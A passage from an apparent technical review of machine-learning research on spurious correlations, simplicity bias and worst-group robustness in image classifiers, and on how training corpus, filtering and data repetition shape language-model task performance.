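This is 0.5 when m = 0 and about 0.007 when m = 5. Early in training, every image has a margin near zero and affects the weights about equally. If water is easier to detect than the shape of a gull, the weights that respond to water grow first, and margins rise on 95% of the images. By the time those margins reach 5, each of these images affects the weights about 1/75 as much as it did at the start, although the network may have learned little about birds from it. Most of the remaining gradient comes from the 240 or so exceptions. The network can fit those by learning to recognise birds or by memorising incidental details of each image. Either way, the training loss falls to nearly zero and learning almost stops.

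The Waterbirds results fit this order of events. After one pass through the training data, the ordinarily trained network scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% in the worst group, close to what the background alone would give. After 300 passes, worst-group accuracy had risen to 60.0%, so the network must have learned something about birds that carried over to new images. But by then it had fitted every training image, and it still misclassified 40% of the worst group.

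*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for the way in which a frequent feature slows the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), researchers at the Montreal institute Mila and elsewhere worked out a mathematical account. Let z_j be the strength of a trained network's response to feature j, and s_i the strength of feature i in the data. Feature i starves feature j if

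dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0,

which means that making feature i stronger leaves the network responding less to feature j. They proved that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap in the examples. The proof covers very wide networks that behave almost linearly during training. In an accompanying toy experiment, they moved two classes of points slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them. A network that had previously used both coordinates now used only one. Longer training, other optimisers, other architectures and several standard forms of regularisation did not bring the second coordinate back. What did was a penalty on the size of the network's outputs in place of its weights, a method called spectral decoupling that needs no information about groups.

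In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to measure how completely an easy feature can displace a harder one. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. In one dataset, each image had a handwritten digit on top and a photograph below. A zero always came with a car and a one always with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs among the test images did not change the networks' predictions, whereas shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks had ignored the photographs, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on photographs alone.

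A second experiment comes closer to Waterbirds, because the simple feature was also the less reliable one. It predicted the label 95% of the time, while each complex feature predicted it perfectly. Small networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored 94% to 95% on new data. They had fitted 98% to almost 100% of the training examples, so they had evidently memorised many of those for which the simple feature predicted the wrong label. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not solve the problem. When the data did not contain the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

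These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues hypothesize that the spurious features in real data are simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations used artificial data because there was no rigorous general definition of a feature. They define one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. The networks trained on Waterbirds ignored the birds less thoroughly than Shah's networks ignored the photographs, since otherwise their worst-group accuracy would have stayed near zero.

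### Larger models on the same images

If a network fails because it can memorise the exceptions, a larger network might do worse. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They trained with a reweighted loss that gives every group the same total weight, so on Waterbirds each waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. On CelebA they varied the width of a ResNet-10. The narrowest network could not fit all the training images, and its worst-group error on the test set was 25.6%. The widest networks fitted all of them and had a lower average error, but their worst-group error was above 60%.

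In one Waterbirds experiment, researchers passed each image through a fixed pretrained network, converted the output into as many as 10,000 random features, and trained a simple classifier on them. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with only 90 features. Classifiers large enough to fit every training image all had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

In simulated data, this harm occurred when the majority groups made up a large share of the training set, so that the shortcut worked for most examples, and the spurious feature was less noisy than the core feature, which determines the label. With 90% of the examples in the majority groups and a much less noisy spurious feature, worst-group error rose from 28.5% for the best small model to about 55% for very large ones. When the groups were equal in size, large models had a lower worst-group error than any small one. Large models also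 did best when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise.

Their explanation rests on how many examples a model has to memorise. In the linear version of their theory, training a large model leads to the smallest weights that fit all the data, and each memorised example makes the weights larger. Let n be the number of training examples and n_min the number of exceptions to the shortcut. For suitable constants a, b and c, some model that uses only the spurious feature satisfies

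‖w‖² ≤ a + b · n_min,

while every model that uses only the core feature satisfies

‖w‖² ≥ c · n.

The first bound depends on the number of exceptions because the spurious feature classifies the other examples correctly. The second grows with the size of the whole dataset because a noisy core feature leads to errors on a fixed fraction of all examples. In an invented example, suppose the bird is hard to make out in 200 of 1,000 images and the background is misleading in 50. A model that uses the background then has to memorise 50 images, compared with 200 if it uses the bird. If the background were misleading in 500 images, or the bird unclear in only 20, using the bird would require less memorisation.

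This also explains why reweighting stops working once a model can fit every example. The smallest model weights that fit them all are the same however much each example counts in the loss.

The number of memorised examples can't be the only thing that determines which feature a network uses. In Shah's experiment with the unreliable simple feature, the complex features required no memorisation, but the networks still used the simple one. Sagawa's simulation made the two features equally easy to learn. A network can therefore favour a feature because it is easier to learn or because it leaves less to memorise, and on Waterbirds the background probably has both advantages.

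Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) reported a more favourable result for large models in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of the language model BERT, and found that making the models larger generally did not raise worst-group error. Pretrained models improved with size on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error than one with 18 layers. Size made little difference on CelebA, and networks trained from scratch did not improve with size on any dataset.

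The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Pham and colleagues trained without reweighting. Sagawa and colleagues had also found that size did no harm under that kind of training, where worst-group error was high at every size. Pham's experiments show that a larger pretrained network can reduce this error, but not that size is harmless under the reweighted loss. Sagawa's 2020 Waterbirds experiment used the same pretrained network throughout and enlarged only the classifier on top of it, so it could not have detected a benefit from better pretraining.

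### Training for the worst group

The 2019 study that introduced Waterbirds also tested a remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). It replaces the average loss with

max over groups g of (average loss on group g).

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. During training, it raises the weights of groups with high loss and scales each update by the weight of the example's group. Unlike fixed reweighting, it can give more weight to a group that turns out to be harder than its size suggests.

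When a network can fit the whole training set, group DRO gets little training signal because the loss on the worst group also falls to zero. Under standard settings, it raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds, but accuracy stayed at 41.1% on CelebA. Group DRO became far more effective when Sagawa and colleagues prevented the network from fitting the training set perfectly. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% with a penalty on large weights 10,000 times the usual strength, and 86.0% when training stopped after one pass through the data. The same two measures lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training to 21.3% and 6.7% respectively, since a model that minimises the average loss and can't fit every example tends to fit small groups poorly. Adding a term that gives priority to small groups, which overfit more, brought group DRO with the strong penalty to 90.5%.

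The table compares the methods after the researchers had tuned the penalty and the stopping time for each.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal weight for each group | 95.1% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

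On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by almost 28 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points. Developers can use it only if somebody has already identified the shortcut and labelled each training image by group. The experiment also used a validation set with balanced backgrounds, and the researchers warn that tuning would be harder without one. Approximate group labels may be enough, however. When the researchers defined the CelebA groups by lipstick instead of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training under the same strong penalty.

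### Discarding data and retraining the last layer

A simpler remedy that follows from the memorisation argument is to delete majority examples until the shortcut no longer helps. Sagawa and colleagues tried this in 2020 by removing images at random until every group was as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images per group, less than 5% of the training set. On CelebA, it leaves only 3.4% of the training set, yet a large network trained on those images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the CelebA images with reweighting, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%.

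Larger models had lower worst-group error when trained on the balanced subsets, although they had higher worst-group error when trained on the full data. Whether extra model size helped therefore depended on the group proportions in the training set, and thousands of additional majority images did not make up for the imbalance. Like group DRO, this kind of data pruning requires group labels. It also discards usable data, and a balanced dataset does not guarantee equal performance. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), a preference for simple patterns can put a group at a disadvantage if its examples are more complex for the model, even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut.

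In 2022, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson proposed deep feature reweighting, which keeps the network that ordinary training produced and retrains only its final layer on data with groups of equal size. This can work only if the earlier layers already represent both the bird and the background, because retraining changes only how the final layer weighs them. Developers need group labels only for the images used in the retraining.

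Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied deep feature reweighting, which retrains a model's last layer on balanced data, to satellite photographs. They trained models on images from 2002 to 2012, tested them on images from 2016 and 2017, and scored them by accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. Starting from a pretrained CLIP network and retraining the last layer each improved effective robustness, and combining them improved it most. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images, which suggests that they repaired different faults.

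### Pretraining and a small, clean dataset

In a simplified case, Cohen-Wang and colleagues could prove why pretraining would leave a shortcut in place. They considered a linear classifier whose fine-tuning data vary in only some of the possible directions. Gradient descent then ends at

w = w* + P w_init,

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data, w_init is the set of weights from pretraining, and P keeps only the part of those weights that lies outside the directions covered by the data. Pretraining decides how the classifier treats inputs that vary in new directions. Everywhere else, the fine-tuning data overrule it. A correlation between birds and backgrounds lies entirely within what the data cover, so a better starting point would not remove it.

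The theorem assumes that no linear classifier fits the fine-tuning data perfectly, so it does not cover large models that memorise the exceptions. The researchers therefore also tested image networks, using altered versions of ImageNet. Two of the alterations were shifts within the range of the training data: a colour tint that matched the class during training but not afterwards, and a change in the frequency of the classes. Pretrained networks had almost no effective robustness to either, even when the researchers varied the strength of the bias. They had substantial effective robustness to tints not seen in fine-tuning and to upside-down images.

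This does not necessarily contradict the finding that larger pretrained networks do better on Waterbirds, because Pham and colleagues measured plain worst-group error, which can fall when a network becomes more accurate in general. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also mention a finding from language tasks that pretrained models generalise better from the few counterexamples in the data, which would help on Waterbirds too. But pretraining did not remove the problem there, since the ResNet-50 that scored 60.0% in the worst group had started from pretrained weights.

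Better fine-tuning data can make a model more robust to spurious correlations. In CelebA, a dataset of portraits, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so gender helps predict hair colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took portraits from CelebA and used an image editor to make a second version of each with the opposite hair colour. Age, gender and hairstyle stayed the same within each pair, so none of them could predict the label. A CLIP model fine-tuned on just 64 of these images, all of women, was more robust than the same model fine-tuned on the whole of CelebA, and its ordinary accuracy was also high. Models trained from scratch on the edited images also became robust, but they needed many more images to reach a similar accuracy, partly because they were worse at extending what they had learned from women to men.

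Editing also worked better than selecting equal numbers from each group. It does not require a complete list of the shortcuts, as long as the editor changes only the hair. Making such an isolated change is feasible for hair colour but would be much harder for a diagnosis from an X-ray.

### Subgroups that an average hides

Worst-group accuracy can reveal a shortcut only if testers have divided the data into the right groups. Most datasets lack these groups, and testers report one accuracy for the whole shifted test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for failing subsets without any group labels. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly. Their optimisation procedure, OODSelect, then looked for a subset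 of a given size on which the models' accuracy correlated as negatively as possible with their in-distribution accuracy.

Across models, in-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. But on a subset of 55,000 of those X-rays (77%), the correlation was −0.60, so models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to be worse on most of the new images. Both results can hold if those models do much better on the remaining images. For example, a model that is 3 points worse than another on 77% of the images and 20 points better on the other 23% is about 2 points better overall.

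The researchers counted a correlation below −0.3 as a reversal. By that measure, these subsets made up about half of a collection of online comments, a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs, and only 6% of a set of sketches.

A search for negative correlations will tend to find some by chance, so the researchers chose each subset with one group of models and measured the correlation on others. The reversal on the X-rays was weaker but still present when the two groups had different kinds of architecture. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal.

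Establishing that shortcuts are the cause is harder. One category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was somewhat more common in the X-ray subset than in the full set (68% against 61%), and the mix of patients by sex and race also differed. These differences show that the subset is not arbitrary, but they do not identify the feature that misled the models. For the datasets without such patient information, the researchers had AI models describe what the selected images had in common, but the descriptions were unreliable.

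## Language-model corpora: whether more compute makes up for the choice of text

Longer training on the same photographs moved most image classifiers along a line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift, while a different training set could move them to another line. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), several of whom had earlier removed drawings from CLIP's training data, looked for the same pattern in more than 6,000 language-model checkpoints. Among models that predicted ordinary text equally well, performance on particular tasks depended mainly on the corpus, the collection of text a model had trained on. Model size, architecture and optimiser settings made little difference.

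A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. If the model gives probability p_i to the token that actually comes i-th in a text of n tokens, its loss on the text is

loss = −(1/n) Σ_i log p_i.

A loss of 3.58 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 36. Validation loss is the loss on held-out text from large general collections. To measure performance on tasks, Mayilvahanan and colleagues gave each model a question and computed its loss on the correct answer alone. Their nine tasks included MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending for a short description) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). Loss on the correct answer changes more smoothly than accuracy. On the harder half of ARC, for example, one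 family of models never did better than chance, yet its loss kept falling smoothly.

### Changing one factor at a time

The team trained models with 59 million to 420 million parameters (adjustable weights) on three corpora. FineWeb-Edu contains web pages selected for educational content, C4 contains cleaned web pages of a more general kind, and The Pile mixes web text with books, code and academic papers. The team used a version of The Pile without copyrighted material. Half the models were Llama-style Transformers. The others used Mamba, an architecture that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. The team also evaluated published models with up to 20 billion parameters, most of them trained on The Pile.

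For each configuration, the researchers plotted task loss against validation loss for many checkpoints and fitted a curve. They then changed one factor, trained new models and checked whether these fell on the same curve. To compare the factors, they calculated the area between the old and new curves over a fixed range of losses. Changing the corpus gave an area of 0.22. Changing the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, gave 0.01. Changing the architecture, model size, optimiser settings or context length (how much text the model can use at once) gave 0.02 each. The optimiser settings included two learning-rate schedules and learning rates that differed by a factor of ten. Even removing duplicate documents from The Pile shifted the curve slightly.

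Some published models lay clearly off the curves of the team's own models, even though they had the same corpus and architecture. The team suspected that weight tying (using the same weights to read tokens and to predict them) caused the difference, but did not test this. Of the factors the team varied, the corpus had by far the largest influence, but other factors may also move a curve.

### The shifted power law

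The curves have the form

L_y = K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y.

- L_x and L_y are one model's losses on two sets of text, here validation text and task answers.
- E_x is the lowest loss on the validation text that models trained on this corpus would approach with unlimited size and data. Some of it reflects the unpredictability of the text, and some reflects what the corpus does not teach.
- E_y is the corresponding floor for the tasks.
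- K sets how much excess task loss goes with a given excess validation loss.
- κ sets how fast one falls with the other. If κ = 1, halving the excess validation loss halves the excess task loss. If κ = 2, it cuts the excess task loss to a quarter.

A simplified derivation shows where the curve comes from. Suppose that both losses approach their floors as powers of compute C, so that L_x − E_x = a·C^(−α) and L_y − E_y = b·C^(−β). Solving the first equation for C and substituting it into the second gives the formula above, with

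κ = β/α and K = b·a^(−β/α).

Compute drops out of the formula, just as a classifier's skill dropped out of the model that Recht and colleagues used to explain the straight line for ImageNet. More compute lowers both losses but leaves K, κ and the two floors unchanged. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a fuller formula with separate terms for model size and number of tokens. They estimated the floors first and then K and κ, using 200 to 800 checkpoints per configuration. The curves fitted well except at some checkpoints with high losses, mostly from early in training.

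### Equal validation loss, unequal task loss

Individual models also show the effect of the corpus. The table shows three Llama models with 417 million parameters, each after about 8 billion tokens of training. The average task loss covers the three tasks shown and the two halves of ARC.

| Training corpus | Average validation loss | Average task loss | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
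| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 | 4.18 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same average validation loss, but the FineWeb-Edu model's task loss was 0.74 lower. It therefore gave each token of a correct answer about twice the probability, typically 1 in 57 compared with 1 in 119 for the C4 model. The Pile model had the lowest validation loss of the three but did much worse on the tasks than the FineWeb-Edu model.

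However, more than four fifths of the gap between FineWeb-Edu and C4 comes from MMLU, whose exam questions are more like educational web pages than like the average page. The C4 model did slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA. Without MMLU, the average gap shrinks to about 0.16, which is no larger than the gap between the Llama and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu. The fitted curves use hundreds of checkpoints, so they are better evidence than any such pair of models that the corpus matters.

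On this account, the corpus determines a model's curve, and size and compute move the model along it. More compute can therefore still help a model trained on a less suitable corpus. Going from 365 to 417 million parameters lowered the C4 model's validation loss from 3.67 to 3.58 and its task loss from 4.92 to 4.78. At that rate, a C4 model would need a validation loss of about 3.1 to match the FineWeb-Edu model's task loss of 4.04. Two points give only a rough slope, but they suggest that a C4 model could get there with much more compute, though only if C4's task-loss floor, E_y, is below 4.04.

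The largest models the team trained had 420 million parameters and used at most about 8.4 billion training tokens, so the evidence for a separation between corpora at larger scales comes from a few published models. The experiments also lacked a pair of test sets like ImageNet and ImageNetV2, which share a task but contain different images. An exam question differs from a web page in format, subject and difficulty, and any of these differences may cause a higher loss on it.

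### Validation loss as a guide to task performance

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, questioned whether such curves are regular enough to rely on. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models, looking for the relation

y = a·e^(cx) + b,

where y is performance on the task and x is validation loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) followed it closely. On the others, performance fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed much noise or no trend.

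These results do not directly contradict the earlier ones, because Lourie and colleagues measured task scores, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers. Loss can fall smoothly while accuracy stays at chance for a long time. But users care about correct answers, so these results still limit what can be concluded from loss. Some of the irregularity came from the experiments themselves. On a set of yes/no questions, models from a second study showed no trend, apparently because their validation losses covered too narrow a range. The trend was clearer among models from the first study, whose losses covered a wider range.

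The choice of validation text can reverse a ranking of corpora. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. When C4 was the validation text, both groups followed the same curve relating validation loss to performance on HellaSwag. When the validation text was code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better at the same validation loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the RedPajama models appeared better when C4 was the validation text and worse when code was.

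This also affects the comparison between FineWeb-Edu and C4, because the two models had equal validation loss only on average over five collections. The FineWeb-Edu model had a lower loss on FineWeb-Edu text (2.90 versus 3.29), and the C4 model did better on C4 text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues redrew their curves with C4 as the validation text and still found a separate curve for each corpus, so the corpus still mattered when the validation text changed. Anyone claiming that one corpus is better than another needs to state the task and the validation text.

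### An optimiser that changed the relation

If the corpus alone set the curve, two models with equal loss on the same corpus should do equally well on the tasks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, report a way to break that rule. Their starting point is that a corpus combines many sources, such as mathematics, code and general text, and training minimises the average of their losses. Two sets of weights can have the same average loss even though one lies close to the best weights for each source and the other lies far from them. For a new task T with best weights θ_T, the loss at nearby weights θ is approximately

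L_T(θ) ≈ L_T(θ_T) + ½ h ‖θ − θ_T‖²,

where h is the curvature of the loss between the two points. Other things being equal, weights closer to θ_T give a lower loss. Chen and colleagues hoped that weights close to the best ones for every training source would also be close to the best ones for new tasks.

An ordinary optimiser adds up the gradients from several small batches of text, all computed at the same weights, and then takes one step. Nexus instead updates a copy of the model after each batch, then passes the copy's total movement to an ordinary optimiser as if it were the gradient. Because each gradient depends on the steps before it, the total movement favours weights at which the gradients from different batches point in similar directions. Nexus needs almost no extra computation.

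Adding Nexus to the standard optimiser AdamW barely changed the pretraining loss of a model with 3 billion parameters (1.606 without Nexus, 1.602 with it). The average task loss fell from 1.633 to 1.601, and average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 40.3%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 44% to 59%. With a different learning-rate schedule, the average task loss again fell by about 0.03, but the GSM8K gain disappeared, with accuracy at 60% without Nexus and 59% with it.

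The experiment also supports part of the earlier result. Muon, a newer optimiser, reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW, but models trained with either optimiser lay on almost the same curve. The exception was a method designed to change the relation between the losses, a possibility Mayilvahanan and colleagues had expressly left open.

Nexus may help most with material that is scarce in the corpus or hard to learn. Chen and colleagues infer this from an experiment in which they raised the share of mathematics in the corpus from 10% to 70%. Nexus's gain on general knowledge grew from 1.1 to 5.8 points, while its gain on mathematics shrank. Other researchers can't easily check the main results, because the training corpus and the text used to measure out-of-distribution loss are private. Nexus did not give the same benefit when combined with Muon.

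### Training on unfiltered web text

Most developers start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and filter out the great majority of it. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue that with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. The title alludes to a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods able to use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

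They define the value of a dataset D as the lowest loss that anyone could obtain from it at any cost:

L*(D) = min over M and N of loss(D, M, N),

where M is the number of parameters and N the number of training steps. Comparisons of filters normally fix the compute budget, which favours data that a model can learn from quickly. Mohri and colleagues instead trained models of many sizes, repeating the data as often as it helped, until the loss stopped improving or they ran out of compute.

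The researchers drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it. One kept only English text (28.2% of the tokens), one removed repetitive documents (leaving 45.3%), and one required common English words such as "the" and "of" (leaving 50.4%). The other two followed complete published procedures, RefinedWeb (leaving 13%) and DCLM-Baseline (leaving 2.1%). The researchers measured the average loss on three cleaner collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and the synthetic texts in Cosmopedia.

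With 15 million parameters, the model trained on unfiltered text did worse than those trained on most of the filtered sets and showed no sign of catching up. With 330 million parameters or more, training on the unfiltered sample eventually beat training on any of the five filtered sets, and larger models reached that point earlier. DCLM-Baseline was at a particular disadvantage because it kept only 2.1% of the sample, about 14 million tokens, but it still lost to the unfiltered text when given 100 million tokens.

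The researchers then added two kinds of text that no developer would choose: additional web documents with their words in random order, and random strings of letters. In the most extreme case, they added eight times as many shuffled documents as there were in the original sample, so only about 10% of the documents were intact. The smallest model got worse with every addition of shuffled text. At 330 million parameters, models trained on all but the most extreme mixture with shuffled documents overtook the model trained on the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens. The researchers expected the model trained on the most extreme mixture to do the same with more training.

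So the larger models learned from the shuffled text. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris" together, which is some evidence that the words are connected. Random strings contain no such information and generally brought no benefit, but they did less harm as models grew.

### Why large models may cope with junk

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can handle junk in parts of the network that do not interfere with the rest. They prove a simple version for a linear model whose rank r limits how many independent patterns it can represent. The data come from several tasks, each with its own pattern, and the lowest possible error is

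error = noise + Σ_{j>r} σ_j²,

where σ_1, σ_2 and so on are the strengths of the patterns in decreasing order. A model with enough rank represents every pattern, so the additional tasks cost it nothing. A smaller model has to leave out the weakest patterns, which may include useful ones if the junk is plentiful.

The proof assumes that inputs from different tasks never overlap, so the model can always tell which task an input belongs to. Nguyen and colleagues assumed nearly the opposite in their theory of mixed image sources, where a single linear classifier had to serve every source and ended up averaging them. Whether mixing does harm may therefore depend on whether the model has the capacity to keep the sources apart and whether the input contains enough information to identify them.

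One detail of the shuffled-text experiment supports this view. The model trained with shuffled documents at twice the size of the original sample had a lower loss over whole documents than the model trained without them. It lost this advantage on the first token, where a model has no evidence yet of whether the document is shuffled. Mohri and colleagues do not expect larger models to overcome this, since added capacity does not supply that evidence.

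They conjecture that language models resist covariate shift but not wrongly labelled data. Strange documents leave the correct continuation of a normal sentence unchanged, whereas enough documents stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen would teach the model a falsehood. A simple formula shows when a filter would help. Let P be the proportion of relevant training examples that give the correct answer, let c be the proportion of correct examples that the filter keeps, and let w be the proportion of wrong ones that it keeps. Then filtering reduces the loss by

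−log( P + (1 − P)·w/c ).

Filtering lowers the loss only if w, the share of wrong examples kept, is smaller than c, the share of correct examples kept. Suppose a filter keeps 80% of correct examples and 20% of wrong ones. If half the examples were correct before filtering, the loss falls by 0.47. If 95% were correct, it falls by only 0.04. A severe filter that keeps 2% of correct examples and 3% of wrong ones raises the loss.

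This argument favours unfiltered training only if Common Crawl is mostly correct. Mohri and colleagues checked four MMLU subjects by searching for documents with matching keywords and asking an AI model whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, they found an average of 2.03 supporting documents and 0.14 contradicting ones. In world religions, they found an average of 5.89 supporting documents and no contradicting ones. Most of the documents did neither. This is weak evidence about the web as a whole, because popular falsehoods are unlikely to concern exam subjects with rare keywords. The researchers also acknowledge that models trained on everything may learn some inaccuracies.

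### The compute this would take

The larger the sample, the more passes a model needs before unfiltered text beats RefinedWeb. A model with one billion parameters needed about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens, about three passes at 2 billion tokens and about ten at 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but never on the largest.

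Extrapolating to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens, the researchers estimate that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at about 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOPs), or basic arithmetic steps. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. Using that much compute in four passes through the collection would require a model with about 170 trillion parameters, by the usual approximation that training FLOPs equal six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

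The two extrapolation methods gave similar answers, and both fitted the measurements closely. But the largest sample held 10 billion tokens, so the estimate extends the trend by a factor of 24,000. The estimate also applies only to RefinedWeb, not to better filters that someone might develop. The researchers expect filtering to remain important for any budget below the estimate.

These results do not show that compute can replace missing data. The unfiltered sample contains everything in the filtered versions and more, so the large models had more varied text as well as more compute. By contrast, training a model for longer on photographs to get it to recognise sketches adds compute but no new kind of image. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could recommend careful curation because their models saw a limited number of tokens, so each junk token displaced a better one. Mohri and colleagues let their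 models repeat the data until there was little left to learn from it.

### Repeating a limited corpus

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that repeating training documents does more harm at larger scale. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random, with replacement, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million, so small pools produced many repeats. They compared each model with one that had the same compute but almost no repeated documents. Limited pools did little harm to the smallest models, but the loss of the largest ones rose well above the level expected from the small models. Trial runs with small models can therefore fail to reveal a shortage of data.

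A formula with three fitted constants described the penalty:

relative increase in loss ≈ a · C^β · K^(−γ),

where C is compute and K is now the number of distinct documents. It predicted the losses with an average error of about 0.8%. Model size was not the only thing that changed, however. Kazdan and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more training tokens, so a model ten times larger also repeated the same pool about ten times as often. The experiment shows what happens when developers scale up in the usual way on a fixed corpus, but it does not separate the effect of size from that of repetition.

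A further experiment suggests why size could matter by itself. Kazdan and colleagues took 1,000 documents, made altered versions such as translations into Chinese, French and German, and compared the gradients from each original with those from its altered versions. In weak models, the gradients from a document and its translation were no more similar than those from two unrelated English documents, but in stronger models they were clearly more similar. A strong model therefore learns less that is new from a translation than a weak model does.

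They express this as an effective sample size. If n documents carry K distinct meanings, and ρ is the share of the variation in the gradients that comes from meaning instead of wording, the number of effectively independent documents is about

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K).

Ten million documents with one million distinct meanings are equivalent to about five million independent documents for a weak model (ρ = 0.1), but only about 0.9 million for an ideal model (ρ = 1). Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to test this directly, so they used exact copies as a stand-in, which they describe as a worst case. They also measured the similarity of 192 million documents and found that near-duplicates in meaning became much more common in collections of more than about 10 million. In a synthetic corpus, the same acceleration began at about a tenth of that size.

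This is evidence against relying on more compute with a fixed corpus, and it helps explain why unfiltered text gave better results in the experiments of Mohri and colleagues. At equal compute, training on 13% of a sample repeats each document almost eight times as often as training on all of it. If repetition does more harm as training scales up, so will strict filtering. Both studies support using a large supply of distinct text, although Mohri and colleagues are more optimistic about how long a large model can keep learning from the same documents.

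### From ordinary loss to distribution shift

Few of these experiments test distribution shift in the sense used for image classifiers. Kazdan and colleagues measured ordinary loss on general text. Mohri and colleagues trained on raw web pages and tested mainly on cleaner ones, but raw web pages include clean ones, so the shift was mostly in proportions. The comparisons of training corpora come closer, because they test on exam questions and stories with missing endings, which differ from most web text. Even there, a higher task loss may show that a model lacks knowledge, not that it is brittle. Only Chen and colleagues measured loss on a text collection that they explicitly treated as out-of-distribution, and Nexus improved it by 0.012.

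A study of image models tests changed inputs more directly and finds a larger role for model size. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered photographs with noise, coloured shapes, pasted objects and other corruptions, and also used the renditions in ImageNet-R. They measured the share of correctly classified images that a model got wrong after the change. On average, this failure rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. By these figures, going from the smallest training set to the largest would lower the failure rate about as much as making the model ten times larger.

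The comparison does not separate the effect of model size from that of data quantity, because models with more parameters tended to have more training data (a correlation of 0.59) and neither of the two figures controls for the other factor. The models also differed in architecture, training method and data quality. The best model, from the DINOv2 family, had a failure rate of 10.3% after training on a curated collection, and models from another family did almost as well with roughly 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues did not adjust for ordinary accuracy, so the gains from size could reflect the undisputed tendency of models with higher ordinary accuracy to have higher accuracy under shift. Larger size may not give language models the same protection against deliberate attack, since research presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 found that, without safety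 training, larger language models were not consistently more robust.

Zimmerli and colleagues also tried to fix a weakness by training on examples of it. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs, half of which had geometric patterns laid over them, and then tested the networks on new patterns. The networks performed better on new arrangements of the shapes, but not on new colours.

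## Robots, tool-using agents and physics models: more variety versus more of the same data

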